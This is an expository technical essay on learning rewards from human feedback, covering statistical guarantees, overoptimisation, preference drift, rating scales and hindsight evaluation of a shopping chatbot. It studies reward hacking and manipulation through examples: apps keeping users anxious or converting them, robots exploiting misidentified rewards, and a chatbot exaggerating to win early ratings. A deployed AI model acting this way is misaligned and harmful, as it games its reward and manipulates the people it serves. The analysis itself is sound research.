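Suppose a man's digital assistant can either leave him in his current cognitive state, which long experience has shown to be worth 12 a day, or nudge him into one of ten unfamiliar states, each truly worth 10 a day. Its estimates for the unfamiliar states are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5. Each estimate has a 34% chance of exceeding 12, but there is a 98.5% chance that at least one of them will. The assistant will therefore almost certainly change his state, and he will lose 2 a day. The highest of the ten estimates averages 17.7, so the assistant will typically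 forecast a gain of nearly 6. With a hundred unfamiliar states, the highest estimate would average 22.5.

The assistant can correct its overestimate of the new state if the error came from having too little data and the change is reversible. Once the man is in that state, his feedback should show that it is worth only 10, and the assistant can change him back. But if the method overestimates the state because it has a wrong model of how he behaves there, it will make the same mistake with the new feedback.

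### What comparisons can guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how quickly estimates improve with more data. They assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of each situation and action. Take the estimate that makes the observed choices most likely, and look at its errors in the reward differences between the pairs that the person compared. After $n$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the root-mean-square size of these errors is at most about

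$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{2+e^{M}+e^{-M}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $M$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, that the method allows. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

Because of the factor $\kappa$, raising $M$ from 1 to 10 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee by about 19 million. The increase is so large because near-unanimous choices reveal little about the strength of a preference. The figure is a worst case, and real data may require far fewer comparisons.

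The guarantee also covers only differences like those in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest estimate gives an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the method collects. Something similar can happen in a simpler case. Suppose a method has compared three common options thousands of times and a rare option only once, against the best of the three. The rare option is worse by 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$ there is a 27% chance that the person picked it anyway. If they did, the best-fitting estimate for the rare option is the highest value the method allows, and the system will keep choosing that option even after more comparisons of the common ones.

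Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to choose policies pessimistically. They score each policy by the lowest value it receives under any reward function that fits the data reasonably well, then choose the policy with the highest score. In the four-action problem, the loss under this rule shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. They confirmed the contrast in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times for each sample size. The usual estimate became more accurate on the pairs in the data but still led to poor choices, while the pessimistic rule's loss approached zero.

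Pessimism would stop the assistant from moving the man into a state it had little data on. It would probably do so even if that state were truly worth 20, because the guarantee holds only when the data cover what the best policy does.

### Data for each cognitive state

Natural Bob's choices are evidence about natural Bob's rewards, but not about influenced Bob's unless the method assumes that the two selves have something in common. Suppose a method has 10,000 comparisons, 9,900 from people in the natural state and 100 from people in the influenced state. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the estimates of influenced Bob's rewards will have errors about ten times larger than the estimates of natural Bob's. The estimated total reward for constant influence relies on these less accurate estimates at every step but the first.

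Collecting more data about influenced Bob is also a problem, because nobody can question him until someone has influenced him. The alternative is to ask other people who already believe the conspiracy theories and assume he would answer as they do.

Even with plentiful data for each state, the reward learned for each self would have its own unknown offset. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to comparisons between actions in different situations, and such comparisons could link the two offsets. But Bob would have to make them while in one state or the other, so they would express that self's view of both selves' lives.

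A low average error can hide a large error in a rarely observed state. Suppose a news app collects 99% of its data when a woman is calm and 1% when she is anxious. When she is calm, reading is worth 10 to her at each step, which the app estimates correctly. When she is anxious, reading is worth -5, but the app estimates it at 20 because she reads compulsively. The average error over the data is only 0.25. If that were the largest error, the regret over a hundred steps would be at most 50. But the largest error is 25, and an app that maximizes estimated reward will keep her anxious if it can, because 20 is more than 10. After a hundred steps, she is 1,500 worse off than if she had read while calm. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025), listed in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, warns in its subtitle that low training error does not guarantee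 low regret.

A low enough average error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every situation that a policy could reach. If each situation makes up at least a share $q$ of the data, and the average error is $\eta$, no single error can exceed $\eta/q$, so the regret is at most $2H\eta/q$. In the woman's case $q$ is 0.01, so keeping the possible loss below 1 per step would require an average error below 0.005. The rarer a cognitive state is in the data, the lower the average error must be, and if a state never appears, no average error is low enough to give this guarantee.

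### When the system has to guess the person's state

So far, we have assumed that the person's cognitive state is known, but usually it must be inferred from their words or clicks. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a system that assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and updates these probabilities after every observation. The updates use a learned model of how the hidden state changes and what the person does in each state. Errors in that model add new error to the probabilities at every step.

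They prove that the expected error in the probabilities after $t$ steps is at most

$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,c, \qquad \alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_O) < 1,$$

where $c$ is a bound on the new error per step. The number $\kappa_P$ measures how far people in different hidden states tend towards the same next state. It is 1 if today's state makes no difference to tomorrow's. The number $\kappa_O$ measures how similar the different states look to the system, and is 1 if they look identical. If $\kappa_P$ is 0.8 and $\kappa_O$ is 0.5, then $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the error never exceeds $2c$ however long the interaction lasts.

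This result is more hopeful than quadratic growth, but it depends on people's states fading. If changed people never change back and unchanged people stay as they are, $\kappa_P$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is at least 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. Zolnouri and Cayci say their condition is sufficient but can be overly strict, so errors might stay small in some of these cases too. They also compare the true and estimated probabilities for one fixed record of actions and observations, which leaves out the further divergence that occurs when a wrong model leads the system to act differently.

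Wrong guesses about the hidden state distort the learned rewards because the method attributes a person's choices to the wrong situations. The bound on the reward error has a statistical part, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and a part due to wrong guesses, which more comparisons don't directly reduce. With the paper's settings, the second part is roughly proportional to the square root of the error in the probabilities, so halving it requires cutting that error to a quarter. The theorem also assumes that one fixed reward function covers all the hidden states and that people's comparisons of whole runs follow it. If the hidden states are cognitive states, this means assuming that a person's selves in those states can be compared.

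### Applying today's judgement to later steps

A system can also avoid asking for new feedback by assuming that a person's current judgement will still hold a few steps later. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) tests this in simulated driving and robot tasks. In the driving task, the system shows a supervisor where the car is heading over the next second (ten steps). If the supervisor sees a crash coming and takes over, the method records that they prefer their action to the car's. It records the same preference for the next $L$ predicted positions, although the supervisor has not judged those.

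A larger $L$ gives the method more examples of dangerous positions, but the supervisor's correction is less likely to be the right one further ahead. Cai and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the learned policy, compared with the supervisor's own, is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{opt}} + \delta_{\text{label}}} + \delta_{\text{cover}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error left over from training, $\delta_{\text{label}}$ measures how much the recorded preferences differ from those the supervisor would really have, and $\delta_{\text{cover}}$ measures how much the positions in the data differ from those the car actually reaches. They argue that increasing $L$ raises $\delta_{\text{label}}$ and lowers $\delta_{\text{cover}}$. In the driving task, the success rate rose as $L$ went from 2 to 4 and eventually fell at higher values. They used $L = 6$ for one of the robot tasks.

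At ten steps a second, the best value for driving corresponds to less than half a second. That figure depends on how quickly traffic changes and is little evidence of how long a person's values last. The supervisor wanted the same thing throughout, and the labels went wrong only because the car had moved. If a system labelled later steps with natural Bob's judgements, the labels could go wrong in the same way, and after his conversion they would also be the judgements of a different self.

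## Experiments in which the true reward is known

The bounds in the previous section are worst cases. To measure how much harm an inaccurate reward function does in practice, researchers need to know the true one, which nobody does for a real person. So they write a reward function themselves, or use an existing model as one, and generate feedback from it. They then learn a second reward function from the feedback alone, train a policy on it, and score that policy with the first reward function.

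### Learned rewards that fail a new agent

A common procedure trains the reward function and the agent together. A labeller compares clips of the agent's behaviour, the method updates the reward function, and the agent trains on the updated version. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) ran this loop with simulated labels, then froze the reward function and trained new agents on it from scratch.

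One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward with little effort. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, but the original agent trained for varying lengths of time, up to eight million timesteps. With longer training, the original agent performed better but the new agents performed worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a well-trained agent produces mostly good running, so the labeller compares one good clip with another. The reward function would then learn little about the clumsy movements an untrained agent makes, and couldn't guide a new agent past them.

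Another task was a grid of cells divided into two rooms, with reward for staying in the inner one. When a single neural network was the reward function, some new agents did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. The original agent had seldom visited the outer room, and the network wrongly gave some of the cells there high rewards. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as its predecessor. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so their behaviour did not reveal the problem.

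A system that changes a person's habits faces the same problem, because it moves them into situations where it has little data.

McKinney and colleagues also ran a smaller grid task in which longer training moved the learned reward function further from the true one, by a measure that ignores scale and potential shaping, but the new agents performed no worse. This supports the earlier point that the distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to how much damage the error does. All these tasks are simple, though, and the researchers don't claim that averaging networks would solve the problem in larger systems.

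### Rewards for the wrong features

A reward function can predict people's choices well because it has learned something that merely correlates with what they want. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks, with more than 52,000 comparisons for each. They checked each learned function on new comparisons, then trained one policy on it and another on the true reward.

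| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one. The robot was therefore doing what the function rewarded, so insufficient training of the policies doesn't explain the failures.

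The feeding task shows how this happens. In nearly all the data, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving it towards the back of the patient's head was an improvement. The method learned to reward this backward movement instead of closeness to the mouth. If we measure position in centimetres in front of the mouth, both rules give a spoon at 5 a higher reward than one at 20. But the learned rule also gives a spoon at -20, behind the patient's head, a higher reward than one at 0, at the mouth.

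In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the learned function also received joint angles and speeds as inputs. The robot trained on this function folded its arm and spun. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved the robot's behaviour greatly, although the learned function's accuracy on new comparisons rose only slightly. Tien and colleagues found that some functions with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies, which is consistent with the warning that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

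Irrelevant features may be especially dangerous when people change. While a woman is keen on chess, her long sessions may be the ones she enjoys, so a method that rewards long sessions will predict her choices well. If the app later makes her play compulsively, her sessions will still be long, and the method will still reward them even though she may no longer enjoy them.

### Optimising too hard

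Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of optimising a system more and more strongly for a learned reward. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. In each of 100,000 pairs of replies, the gold model marked the reply it scored higher as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of these labels.

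They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more the new policy favours replies that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

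$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-$n$ the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

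Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If independent, normally distributed noise accounts for half the variance in proxy scores, replies that score 4 above the mean have true scores that average 2 above it. Choosing higher-scoring replies therefore still helps, though less than the proxy scores suggest. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must become less reliable as the replies become more unusual. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think this kind of failure is the main cause of the fall.

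Larger proxies and more data both gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. With a penalty on KL divergence, the gold score stopped improving earlier in training and was no higher at a given divergence. Many later methods train the policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for them.

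The experiment leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. A proxy trained on real people's choices would have the errors measured here as well as any caused by mistakes in the labels.

### How much data supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ replies, and gives no information about any others. If a share $p$ of all replies is relevant to a given request, and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most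 $K$, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

This ceiling on improvement rises very slowly with data. If every reply were relevant ($p=1$), increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by 37%, from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the dataset between the same two sizes and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a line in $M$. A line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. They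 selected among replies that a fixed model had written, so the result may not apply to policies trained on the reward. It also may not apply to human labels.

The theory also suggests letting $K$ grow roughly in line with $\ln(pM)$. If that rule applied to each cognitive state separately, 9,900 comparisons from natural Bob and 100 from influenced Bob could justify only about half as much optimisation against the estimated rewards of influenced Bob as against those of natural Bob.

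But KL divergence measures change in the system's behaviour, not in the person. Suppose a recommender initially shows Bob the conspiracy content 10% of the time and a cookery video 10% of the time. Switching to always showing either one gives a divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, per step. A limit on divergence would therefore restrict both changes equally, even though the conspiracy content converts Bob and the cookery video only teaches him a recipe.

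### Normalising the scores

Adding a constant to a reward model's scores leaves its predictions unchanged, so Gao and colleagues had to choose a zero point before comparing their models. They shifted each model so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. McKinney and colleagues likewise normalised learned rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and noted that this doesn't affect which policy is best.

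That is true for one reward function and a fixed horizon. With two selves, the choice of zero can determine whether the system influences Bob, and here that choice depends on the starting policy. Setting each self's average reward to zero makes influence optimal at horizons of four or more if the starting policy shows him the content half the time, and at horizons of two or more if it always leaves him alone. In the first case, also dividing by each self's standard deviation is equivalent to the equal-variance rule, under which the system leaves Bob alone at every horizon.

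Experiments with a single reward function would never reveal this effect of a routine step in the software.

### Benchmark accuracy and trained policies

Developers can't run a full training experiment for every reward model, so they use benchmarks. A typical item has a request and two replies, one known to be better, and a model's score is the share of items in which it ranks the better reply higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) introduces a harder benchmark, on which models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The paper reports that reward models' scores on this benchmark correlate highly with their results in best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning.

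Other studies give less reason to rely on benchmark accuracy in general. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse trained policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a positive relationship overall, with exceptions that depend on how easily a policy can exploit the reward model. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making replies longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter model kept their length much more stable.

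The clearest comparison is in *R-Align* (2026), which took two reward models with similar benchmark scores and used each to train the same language model in the same way. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one of the trained models collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions.

Part of the explanation may be that ranking accuracy counts every error equally. Ranking two terrible replies in the wrong order matters little if the policy no longer produces either. But if the reward function overrates even one strange reply, the policy can learn to produce it every time, which ruins training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures that weight errors by the harm they do to training. These measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ranking accuracy did, but their correlation with performance was sometimes still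 weak.

These benchmarks also don't test whether rewards can be summed across time. The original RewardBench has 2,985 requests with two replies each, and it compares only replies to the same request. If the requests came from people in different cognitive states, a model could score 100% even if its rewards were shifted by an arbitrary constant for each state.

### Users whose preferences change

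Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, simulate a change of preferences using real ratings. Their data come from 1,500 people who rated replies from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 1. At each step, the system chooses one of four replies for a user and sees only that reply's rating. After training on part of the data, the system meets users whose ratings the researchers have turned upside down, replacing each rating $r$ with

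$$r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r.$$

If the scale runs from 0 to 1, a reply that was worth 0.9 to a user is now worth 0.1. The researchers made this change for a quarter, half or three quarters of the users.

A system that always picks the reply with the highest predicted rating may be slow to notice such a change, because it learns nothing about the replies it doesn't pick. PEARL therefore chooses the reply with the highest value of

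$$\mu_k + \gamma\,\varepsilon_u\,\sigma_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the predicted rating of reply $k$, $\sigma_k$ is the model's uncertainty about it, $\varepsilon_u$ is a running average of recent errors for user $u$, and $\gamma$ is a constant. When predictions for a user go wrong, $\varepsilon_u$ rises and the system tries replies it is less sure about.

Uncertainty normally only shrinks as data accumulate. PEARL raises it again after a surprising error, but mainly for replies similar to the one that caused the error. The idea is that a user who starts to want longer answers probably still wants accurate ones, so the system shouldn't discard everything it has learned about that user.

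The table gives average ratings in the last of ten passes through the data.

| Method | No change | 25% of users | 50% of users | 75% of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| Highest prediction, with updates | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| Model that never updates | 0.664 | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Random choice | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

Updating the model matters most. When three quarters of the users' preferences changed, the model that never updated did worse than random choice because it kept giving people what they used to like. When half the users' preferences changed, PEARL's selective forgetting raised the score from 0.616 to 0.641. Methods that simply discarded old data scored at most 0.560.

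PEARL took the lead only after the first pass. On that pass, choosing the highest prediction was better by 1.3 points when a quarter of the users had changed, and the two methods were about equal when half had. Real users would not rate the same replies ten times, so the first pass may better show how the methods would perform in practice. In a test with more gradual change, the ratings of three quarters of the users were inverted over three passes and then stayed inverted. PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of choosing the highest prediction, but only 0.2 points ahead of the version without selective forgetting.

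The simulated change also doesn't quite match the argument for the method. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that a person usually changes in only some respects, but their test reverses everything about some users and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Whether the old and new rewards can be added

PEARL shows that a system can track a changed reward function. It doesn't test whether the old and new rewards should be added together, because its formula for inverting a rating keeps the scale fixed. PEARL assumes that a rating of 0.9 is equally good before and after the change, and its reported averages treat changed and unchanged users alike.

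The zero point does not affect the comparison between methods, because the researchers decide which users change and the system cannot influence this. If the system could convert users, the zero point could affect the comparison.

The unit does matter. With half the users changed, PEARL's average shortfall from the best available reply was 0.227 for changed users and 0.240 for unchanged ones. Choosing the highest prediction gave 0.355 and 0.190. PEARL therefore gained 0.128 for each changed user and lost 0.050 for each unchanged one. If a unit of reward for a changed user is worth $k$ units for an unchanged one, PEARL is better only when

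$$0.128k > 0.050,$$

or when $k$ is above about 0.39. Elsewhere the paper describes the methods as performing similarly for unchanged users, which would put the threshold close to zero. PEARL's advantage probably survives any plausible exchange rate, then, but that is a conclusion about these numbers and would not hold for every pair of methods.

A change in how someone uses the scale would be harder to handle. Suppose a woman starts rating every reply 20 points lower but still prefers the same ones. PEARL would register large errors and start experimenting on her, even though it was already choosing the right replies. A single low rating isn't enough to distinguish a change in her preferences from a change in her standards. Inverting the ratings avoids this problem because the researchers know that every change is a change in preferences.

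An experiment closer to the accuracy condition would simulate Bob, with known rewards for both selves and a system whose actions can convert him. Researchers could check whether the learned totals rank the policies correctly. If the feedback were only pairwise choices within each state, the proofs described earlier imply that the ranking would depend on the method's choice of zero. With richer feedback, such as comparisons between a step and no step, researchers could measure how much data is needed to rank the policies correctly. The experiment still couldn't establish whether a real person's rewards before and after a conversion share a scale, because the researchers would have built a shared scale into the simulation.

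## Measurements on people and on deployed systems

Researchers studying real people have no known reward function to check their estimates against, so they look for conflicts between a person's judgements. They ask someone the same question twice, ask how she feels about a purchase before and after she learns how it turned out, or compare what she clicks on with what she says she wants.

### The same question in several sessions

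Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients, each described by eight features, should get the only available kidney. The features included years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, years of life gained from the transplant and past violent crimes. Participants could take part in up to five sessions. According to the paper's extended version (2025), a session took about 22 minutes, and sessions were around 45 hours apart on average.

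Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results cover the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, of whom 318 completed at least four and 132 completed all five. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered at random so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

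The six repeated comparisons varied in difficulty. In one of the easiest, the first patient would gain five more years of life, but the second did better on all seven other features. In one of the hardest, the first patient had waited two years longer, would work ten more hours a week and had no violent convictions. The second had two convictions, but also had two more children to support and would gain five more years of life.

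Keswani and colleagues measured how often each person gave an answer other than their most common one to a repeated comparison. This rate, which they call response instability, averaged between 6% and 20% depending on the comparison, and was higher for harder comparisons.

People are less consistent than these percentages suggest. Someone who gives her usual answer 80% of the time will contradict herself in 32% of pairs of answers. Someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would depart from her more common answer only about 38% of the time, because the more common answer is whichever side came up more. An instability of 20% is therefore more than half of what chance would produce.

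Participants were also less stable when they used more of the features and when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude from these patterns that the reversals are not just random noise. The effect of difficulty only weakly supports this conclusion, because random noise alone would produce the same effect under the Bradley-Terry model. With $\beta = 1$, reversals would occur 6% of the time when the preferred patient leads by 2.75 units and 20% of the time when the lead is 1.39 units.

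### Noise and drift

If a man picks the first patient on Monday and the second on Friday, he may have changed his mind or he may have made a mistake on one of the two days. Repeating questions after both short and long gaps helps distinguish these explanations. His preferences are unlikely to change within twenty minutes, so disagreement within a session is mostly noise. Any extra disagreement between sessions suggests that his preferences have drifted.

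Let $D_{\text{short}}$ be the share of repeated questions that people answer differently within a session, and $D_{\text{long}}$ the share they answer differently in two separate sessions. If slips are independent and equally common throughout, and $d$ is the chance that the underlying preference reversed between the sessions, then

$$D_{\text{long}} = D_{\text{short}} + d\,(1 - 2D_{\text{short}}), \qquad d = \frac{D_{\text{long}} - D_{\text{short}}}{1 - 2D_{\text{short}}}.$$

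For example, if people contradict themselves 18% of the time within a session and 26% of the time between sessions, about one preference in eight has reversed. Without the repeats within a session, a researcher might attribute all 26% to changes of mind.

The method can overestimate drift in two ways. People may remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which makes disagreement over short gaps too low. A mood that lasts for a whole session has the same effect. Using several long gaps helps distinguish moods from lasting changes, because passing moods should make disagreement jump between sessions and then stay level however long the gap, whereas lasting changes should make it keep rising.

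Keswani and colleagues' study had both kinds of repeat, but their measure of response instability pools them, so the 6% to 20% includes slips as well as real changes. A separate analysis gives better evidence of drift. For each participant, they fitted one model to the answers from each session, then checked how often two sessions' models made the same choice on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, with a weak but statistically significant rank correlation of $-0.12$.

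A model with eight features fitted to 60 noisy answers will be inaccurate, so two sessions' models would disagree even if the person never changed. But that inaccuracy should be about the same however long the gap between sessions, so it can't easily explain the decline. Practice might explain it, because someone who returns after a week has usually judged many more patients in the meantime, and the study can't separate the effect of those judgements from the effect of time.

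To study how people changed, the researchers split participants at the median by how stable their answers were, and separately by how stable their models were. The 147 people who were stable in both ways relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been taking a shortcut because they were tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A system that learns from them should trust the early answers in the first case and the late answers in the second, but their choices are the same in both cases.

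The 153 people who were unstable in both ways kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total change in these weights. This is weaker evidence of real change than it looks, because the total sums squared changes from one session to the next and can never fall. Random errors in the fitted weights would also make it rise.

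These people were harder to predict. With one common type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for them than for people who were stable in both ways. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can predict random answers. But when the researchers trained a model on a single session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the unstable group grew with the number of questions since training in three cases out of four. Errors also grew, though less, for the most stable group when the model was trained on any of the first three sessions.

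In the study, members of the public made hypothetical decisions about allocating kidneys to strangers. Those who completed every session did so over a little more than eight days. The study is good evidence that one session is not enough to learn someone's moral preferences, but weaker evidence about how people evaluate their own lives before and after something changes them.

### People who rate language models

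The same question applies to people who compare chatbots' replies. Lambert points out that a rater's preferences may shift while she labels many examples in a row, although reward modelling treats her answers as independent. Checking for such a shift would require showing her some of the same replies again.

Developers more often report how much raters agree with each other. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI report that their raters agreed about 73% of the time. The disagreement could come from mistakes or from different preferences. Two raters who always want the same thing but each make a mistake 16% of the time would agree about 73% of the time, and so would two raters who never make mistakes but want different things in 27% of cases.

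Collecting more answers would solve the problem if the raters differ only because of slips, which average out, but if they really disagree, it would only measure the disagreement more precisely. Developers could distinguish these two situations, and also see whether either rater's judgments were changing, by having each rater judge some items twice, with some repeats minutes apart and others weeks apart.

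### Whether a seven stays a seven

The kidney study could detect only changes in which patient people chose. A person can also keep the same preferences but change what she means by a number. Suppose a woman rates her health at 6 out of 10 before a hip operation and at 7 three months after it. When asked at three months to rate her health before the operation again, she gives it a 3. Her improvement is one point measured from her original rating, but four points measured from the revised one.

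Health researchers call this response shift. In a 1999 model, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguish three forms. People may change their internal standards, so that they rate the same health differently. They may change their priorities, for instance caring less about sport and more about seeing friends. Or they may come to mean something different by "quality of life".

When summing rewards, a system should correct for a change of standards, which alters the offset or scale but not the person's evaluation. A change of priorities changes the reward function itself, so correcting for it would remove part of what the person now values.

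Asking people to re-rate the past, as with the woman's hip, is a common test for a change of standards, but it works only if they remember their old condition accurately. The woman may recall the months before her operation as worse than they were, perhaps because she expects an operation to have helped. A system that added up her daily ratings would give the 90 days before the operation 540 points if it used her original answer and 270 if it used her later one.

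Even with fixed standards, verbal scales make averages hard to compare. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, studied surveys in which people describe themselves as "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". These answers rank the levels but don't give the distances between them. If a man is pretty happy on all ten days under one plan, but very happy on five and not too happy on the other five under another, we can't tell from his answers alone which plan makes him happier on average.

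| Values for "not too", "pretty" and "very" happy | Steady plan | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 30 | 25 |

All three sets of values fit his answers, but which plan is better depends on which set is used. Bond and Lang could reverse the standard findings in all nine prominent areas of happiness research they examined by transforming the scale in ways they considered plausible. They also tested whether different groups translate happiness into answers in the same way, and consistently found that the groups don't.

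Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in 2020 that such reversals usually require people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, and that people probably use it roughly linearly. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022), in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, offer evidence from surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over about four decades. People who gave lower ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave soon afterwards, and the relationship was fairly close to linear.

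This makes it hard to dismiss the numbers as arbitrary. A drop from 7 to 6 seems to mean roughly as much as a drop from 4 to 3, at least on average and judged by what people do next. But an average over so many people would barely move if a few of them had completely changed their standards, so we can infer little from it about someone like Bob.

### Judgements before and after the outcome

A customer who rates a shopping assistant's helpfulness right after talking to it doesn't yet know whether the television it recommended will do what she wants. Her rating depends on her expectations, which the assistant can raise by exaggerating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of a chatbot before and after they learned the outcome.

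The researchers compared two versions of a small language model, both trained on feedback from a larger model acting as a simulated customer. The first version learned from feedback given at the end of a conversation, like the human ratings that developers usually train on. The second learned from feedback that took account of what happened after the purchase.

The researchers then tested the two versions of the chatbot with 200 participants, 100 for each version. Each participant shopped for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants saw a list of products with some features hidden and could ask the chatbot about the required feature and the price. They then decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Those who bought something learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose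 whether to keep or return the product.

The researchers also calculated what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores $-1$. Buying one that meets it scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 scores 0.8.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
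|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, and the difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. After they learned the outcome, satisfaction with the first chatbot fell by more than a point, while satisfaction with the second barely changed. Early ratings of the first chatbot had no significant correlation with true utility, so they were of little use for telling who had made a good purchase.

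A developer who added up only the early ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. With the later rating included, the second would have scored 7.40 and the first 6.39. The real-time sum can therefore reward honesty if the horizon is long enough for people to discover they were misled and the system collects their ratings when they do. A chatbot that only records a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation meets neither condition.

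The experiment measured the same people's judgements twice in one sitting. Their information changed in between while their values stayed the same, which makes the case unusually clear. The shoppers had a fixed requirement and the researchers knew which products met it, so they could tell that the later rating was better informed. But the researchers had assigned that requirement. Someone buying a television for herself may discover at home that she never cared about resolution, and researchers would then have no formula for her true utility.

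### What people click on and what they say they want

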